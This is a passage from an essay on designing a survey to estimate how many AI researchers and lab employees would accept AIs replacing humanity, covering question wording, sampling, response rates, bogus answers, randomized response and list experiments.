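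The question also specifies what the AIs are like, because otherwise some respondents might imagine joyful machines while others imagine software that feels nothing. The drawback is that some people reject replacement only because they doubt that machines could ever be conscious, and they would have to set that doubt aside to answer.

| Position | Answers that indicate it |
|---|---|
| Successionism | "Good" or "acceptable" for A or B |
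| Indifference | "I don't mind either way" for A, without accepting B |
| Fatalism | "Yes" to question 3, and disapproval of the outcome they expect |
| Handover | "Yes, I'd want that" to question 2 |

Anyone who accepts only future C, in which humans are merely outnumbered, is not a successionist. Some people will fit two rows, and the survey would show, for instance, how many supporters of handover would also accept a world without humans.

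The questions can be tried on people whose views are already on record. The researcher on the New York balcony would presumably tick "acceptable" for A, and his answer to B would show whether he cares how humanity disappears. The lab employee who told Teslo that rule by an AI wasn't his preferred outcome would probably choose "only if the alternatives were worse" and then "yes, it will take control". Those answers would classify him as a fatalist without anyone having to guess from his tone of voice.

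A survey should report the results for A and B separately. Someone who accepts A but not B is a successionist under the definition used here, yet might risk their life to stop a machine takeover. If a newspaper reported only the combined total, readers would badly misunderstand that person's views. "Acceptable" and "I don't mind either way" are also close in meaning, so some respondents will choose between them almost at random. Readers who think the distinction is too fine could add the two published figures together.

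### Whom to ask

Surveyors can sample conference authors by collecting the names on every paper from the past two years at the main machine-learning conferences, removing duplicates and drawing names at random. Grace's team at AI Impacts and O'Donovan's at University College London have both sampled authors in a similar way, so either could run the survey. Grace's team could also add question 1 to its next survey for a random part of the sample, since it already gives different respondents different questions.

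A small survey that nearly everyone answers would be better than a huge one that most people ignore. In their letter to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, Müller and Bostrom warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". They asked people to respond even if, or especially if, they thought the exercise was "futile or misguided".

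If 5% of respondents are successionists, and nonrespondents are anywhere from half to twice as likely to hold the view, a 15% response rate like that of the 2023 survey would put the true share between about 3% and 9%. A two-thirds response rate would narrow that range to between about 4% and 7%. Surveyors might therefore do better to invite 600 authors, offer each $200 for five minutes, and phone those who don't reply. If two-thirds responded, paying those 400 people would cost $80,000, less than the $138,900 it would cost to pay 2,778 people $50 each. Nobody knows whether $200 would persuade two-thirds of a well-paid profession to respond, though a short questionnaire should help.

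Lab staff are harder to survey. Only the companies have complete lists of their technical employees, and employees won't tell their employer that they would accept human extinction. Each company could send its technical employees single-use links to a questionnaire hosted by a university. The university would receive the answers without names, and the company would never see the answers. The university could then publish only combined figures for all the labs, so that no company had to fear ranking worst.

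*Existential risk from AI survey results* is a partial precedent. The surveyor contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI risk through representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind and other organisations, and 44 (38%) replied, a much higher response rate than either of the big surveys got. But these people already cared about the subject, and the surveyor warned that their views might have affected whether they replied.

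If the companies refused to help, surveyors could build a list from the contributors named in some labs' technical reports on their models and from paper authors who give a lab as their employer. The list would miss people whose work is secret and include some who had since left.

Whoever runs the survey shouldn't have an obvious stake in the answer. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismissed an earlier Blue Rose Research report on AI as a Democratic Party messaging document, citing a last slide about which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a technology think tank with its own views on AI policy, but a survey of successionism by a lab, or by a group campaigning against the labs, would attract the same complaint. Many invitees would make it before deciding whether to answer. A university survey centre that takes no money from AI companies would be a safer choice.

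### How precise is a sample of 400?

The usual margin of error, which covers 95% of random samples, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the true share and *n* is the number of respondents. With 400 respondents and a true share of 5%, this is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 2 percentage points. The survey would most likely find somewhere between 3% and 7%.

That is good enough to improve on Critch's range. If the true share were 1%, about four of the 400 would be successionists, and if it were 10%, about 40 would be, so the two would be easy to tell apart. If none of the 400 held the view, the share would almost certainly be below 1%. Telling 4% from 5% would take thousands of respondents, but it's hard to think of a decision that would depend on the difference.

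Subgroups are a bigger problem. If only 100 of the 400 worked at frontier labs, the margin for them would be more than 4 points, and a true share of 5% might come out as 1% or 9%. Surveyors who want a figure for the labs need 400 lab employees. Sampling a large part of a group reduces the margin somewhat, to about 1.7 points for 400 respondents from a lab with 1,000 technical staff.

All of this assumes that people who tick a box mean it.

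### When four in ten yeses are false

Careless answers can badly distort an estimate of how common a rare view is, because far more people are in a position to claim the view wrongly than to deny it wrongly. When opinion is evenly divided, mistakes in the two directions roughly cancel out. Suppose 3% of 10,000 researchers are successionists, and all 300 say so. If 2% of the other 9,700 tick the wrong box because they are bored, in a hurry or joking, that adds 194 false answers. The survey would then count 494 successionists, or 4.9%, and about 39% of them wouldn't be successionists. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the number of false answers would grow along with the number of true ones.

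Pollsters sometimes detect false answers by asking questions to which almost nobody can truthfully say yes. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a survey of 11,114 American adults who had signed up online to take surveys for small rewards. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 8% to have served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which there have only ever been two. Six percent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew Research Center had made up. In all, 18% said yes to at least one of four such questions. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

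The Holocaust question best illustrates how these respondents can inflate the apparent popularity of a rare belief. In the original opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, a figure the press covered widely. Pew then asked the same question, word for word, in a panel it recruits by post from randomly chosen addresses, and 3% of adults under 30 agreed.

False answers also tend to lean in one direction. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared six online sources, with more than 60,000 interviews in total. In the opt-in sources, 4% to 7% of respondents were bogus, and they tended to pick positive answers. If "yes" means accepting human extinction, people who say yes to everything will all be counted as accepting it.

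A survey of conference authors should do much better than this, because nobody can sign up repeatedly under different names. Mercer describes polls that draw random samples offline as generally immune to the problem. But in a 2023 Pew study, between 1% and 2% of respondents in such panels still answered yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics, which hardly anyone could have done truthfully. Assuming that 2% of AI researchers would answer carelessly is therefore pessimistic but not absurd, and they are probably more likely to give joke answers about human extinction than about their blood pressure.

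Trap questions help identify unreliable respondents. When Mercer removed everyone who had failed one, the share of respondents who said yes to nearly everything fell from 7% to 1%. A survey of AI researchers could ask whether they had reviewed for a conference that doesn't exist. The survey should also randomize the order of the answers, because order can affect which one people choose. On a question about immigration, 43% of Mercer's respondents chose one option when it came first and 34% when it came second.

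Asking respondents to prove who they are would be a mistake. When Mercer kept only those who gave a name and address that matched a voter file, the share who said yes to nearly everything rose from 7% to 12%. Many careful respondents had declined to give their details, while some careless ones had given details that matched. Successionists have even more reason than most people to withhold their names.

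Question 4 may be the best check on whether people mean their answers. Someone who accepts future A and explains that consciousness matters more than biology almost certainly means it, while someone who only writes "lol" is less convincing. If 20 people out of 400 accept it, two readers could read all 20 explanations in 15 minutes and publish the count with and without the doubtful ones.

### Letting people say yes safely

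Successionists who hide their view cause the opposite error, an undercount, and trap questions won't detect them. Survey researchers have two well-known ways to let respondents answer yes without risk to themselves.

The first is called randomized response. Each respondent rolls a die where nobody can see it.

1. Anyone who rolls a 1 answers "yes", whatever they think.
2. Anyone who rolls a 6 answers "no", whatever they think.
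3. Everyone else answers truthfully.

The surveyor sees a yes and can't tell whether it came from the respondent or from the die. But the die is predictable over many rolls. About one-sixth of people will have to say yes, and two-thirds will tell the truth, so the expected share of yeses is

1/6 + (2/3) × *p*

If 5% of respondents are successionists, the expected share of yes answers is 16.7% + 3.3% = 20%. A surveyor who gets 80 yeses from 400 people, or 20%, can estimate the share of successionists by subtracting one-sixth and multiplying the remainder by 1.5, which gives 5%. Only about a fifth of the people who said yes would be successionists, so even if the answers leaked with names attached, anyone who said yes could say it was because of the die.

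The protection makes the estimate much less precise. Most of the yeses carry no information, and the margin of error for 400 people rises from about 2 percentage points to about 6. A true share of 5% could easily be measured as 0% or 10%.

People also have to answer as the die requires. Someone who thinks human extinction would be monstrous, and rolls a 1, has to say that it would be fine. If a tenth of the people who roll a 1 can't bring themselves to say so, the share of yeses falls by about 1.7 points and the estimate falls by 2.5 points, which is half the true figure. Respondents would need to roll a real die, too, because machine-learning researchers won't trust a picture of one on the surveyor's website.

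Whether randomized response is more accurate than a direct question depends on the sample size and how many people would lie if asked directly. If 5% are successionists and half of them deny it when asked directly, a direct survey will find about 2.5%, however many people it covers. With 400 respondents, randomized response would typically miss by about 3 points, so the direct question would still be slightly closer. With 3,000 respondents who all followed the instructions, randomized response would typically miss by only about 1 point, which is clearly better. But 3,000 is roughly Anthropic's entire staff, so a survey of a single lab could hardly be that large.

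The second method, the list experiment, needs no die. The surveyor divides respondents at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements and reports *how many* of them they agree with, but not which. For AI researchers, they might be:

- I would move to another country for a better job.
- Conferences should publish the names of reviewers.
- I would rather teach than manage people.
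- Most papers in my field are too long.

The other group sees the same four statements and a fifth, that it would be acceptable for AIs to replace humanity even if no humans were left. They too report only a number, so someone who answers "3" hasn't revealed whether they agree with the fifth statement.

Because people are assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the same number of harmless statements on average. The surveyor therefore attributes any difference between the averages to the fifth statement, which only the second group sees. If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.05, the surveyor estimates that 5% of people agree with the fifth statement.

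The trouble is that the harmless statements create a great deal of noise. People's counts vary for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction, and the surveyor has to find a difference of 0.05 among them. With 1,000 people in each group and a variance of 1 in the counts, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.088

or about 9 percentage points. If the true share is 5%, the estimate might be anything from −4% to 14%. The survey would have used up 2,000 researchers without being able to tell whether the view exists.

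Careless respondents inflate the estimate. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, because the long one goes up to five. If 2% of respondents do this, they add one percentage point to the estimate. The list also fails to hide the views of anyone who agrees with all five statements, since an answer of 5 reveals that they agree with every one.

| Method | Margin if the true share is 5% | Respondents needed for a margin of 2 points |
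|---|---|---|
| Direct question | About 2 points with 400 people | About 460 |
| Randomized response | About 6 points with 400 people | About 3,500 |
| List experiment | About 9 points with 2,000 people | About 38,000 |

A list experiment would need 38,000 respondents, nearly twice as many people as Grace and colleagues invited to their 2023 survey, and not everyone they invited responded. List experiments can work well for things that a third of the population does but won't admit to, but they are impractical for a view that perhaps one researcher in 20 holds.

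The remaining option is to ask people directly, in an anonymous survey taken on a computer their employer doesn't control. Some successionists will still lie, so the result will be a little too low. Surveyors could roughly estimate the shortfall by adding network scale-up questions, which ask respondents about their colleagues. If 2% of respondents admit to the view, but respondents report that 6% of their colleagues have confided it to them, either the survey has missed many successionists or a few successionists have each told many colleagues and been counted repeatedly.
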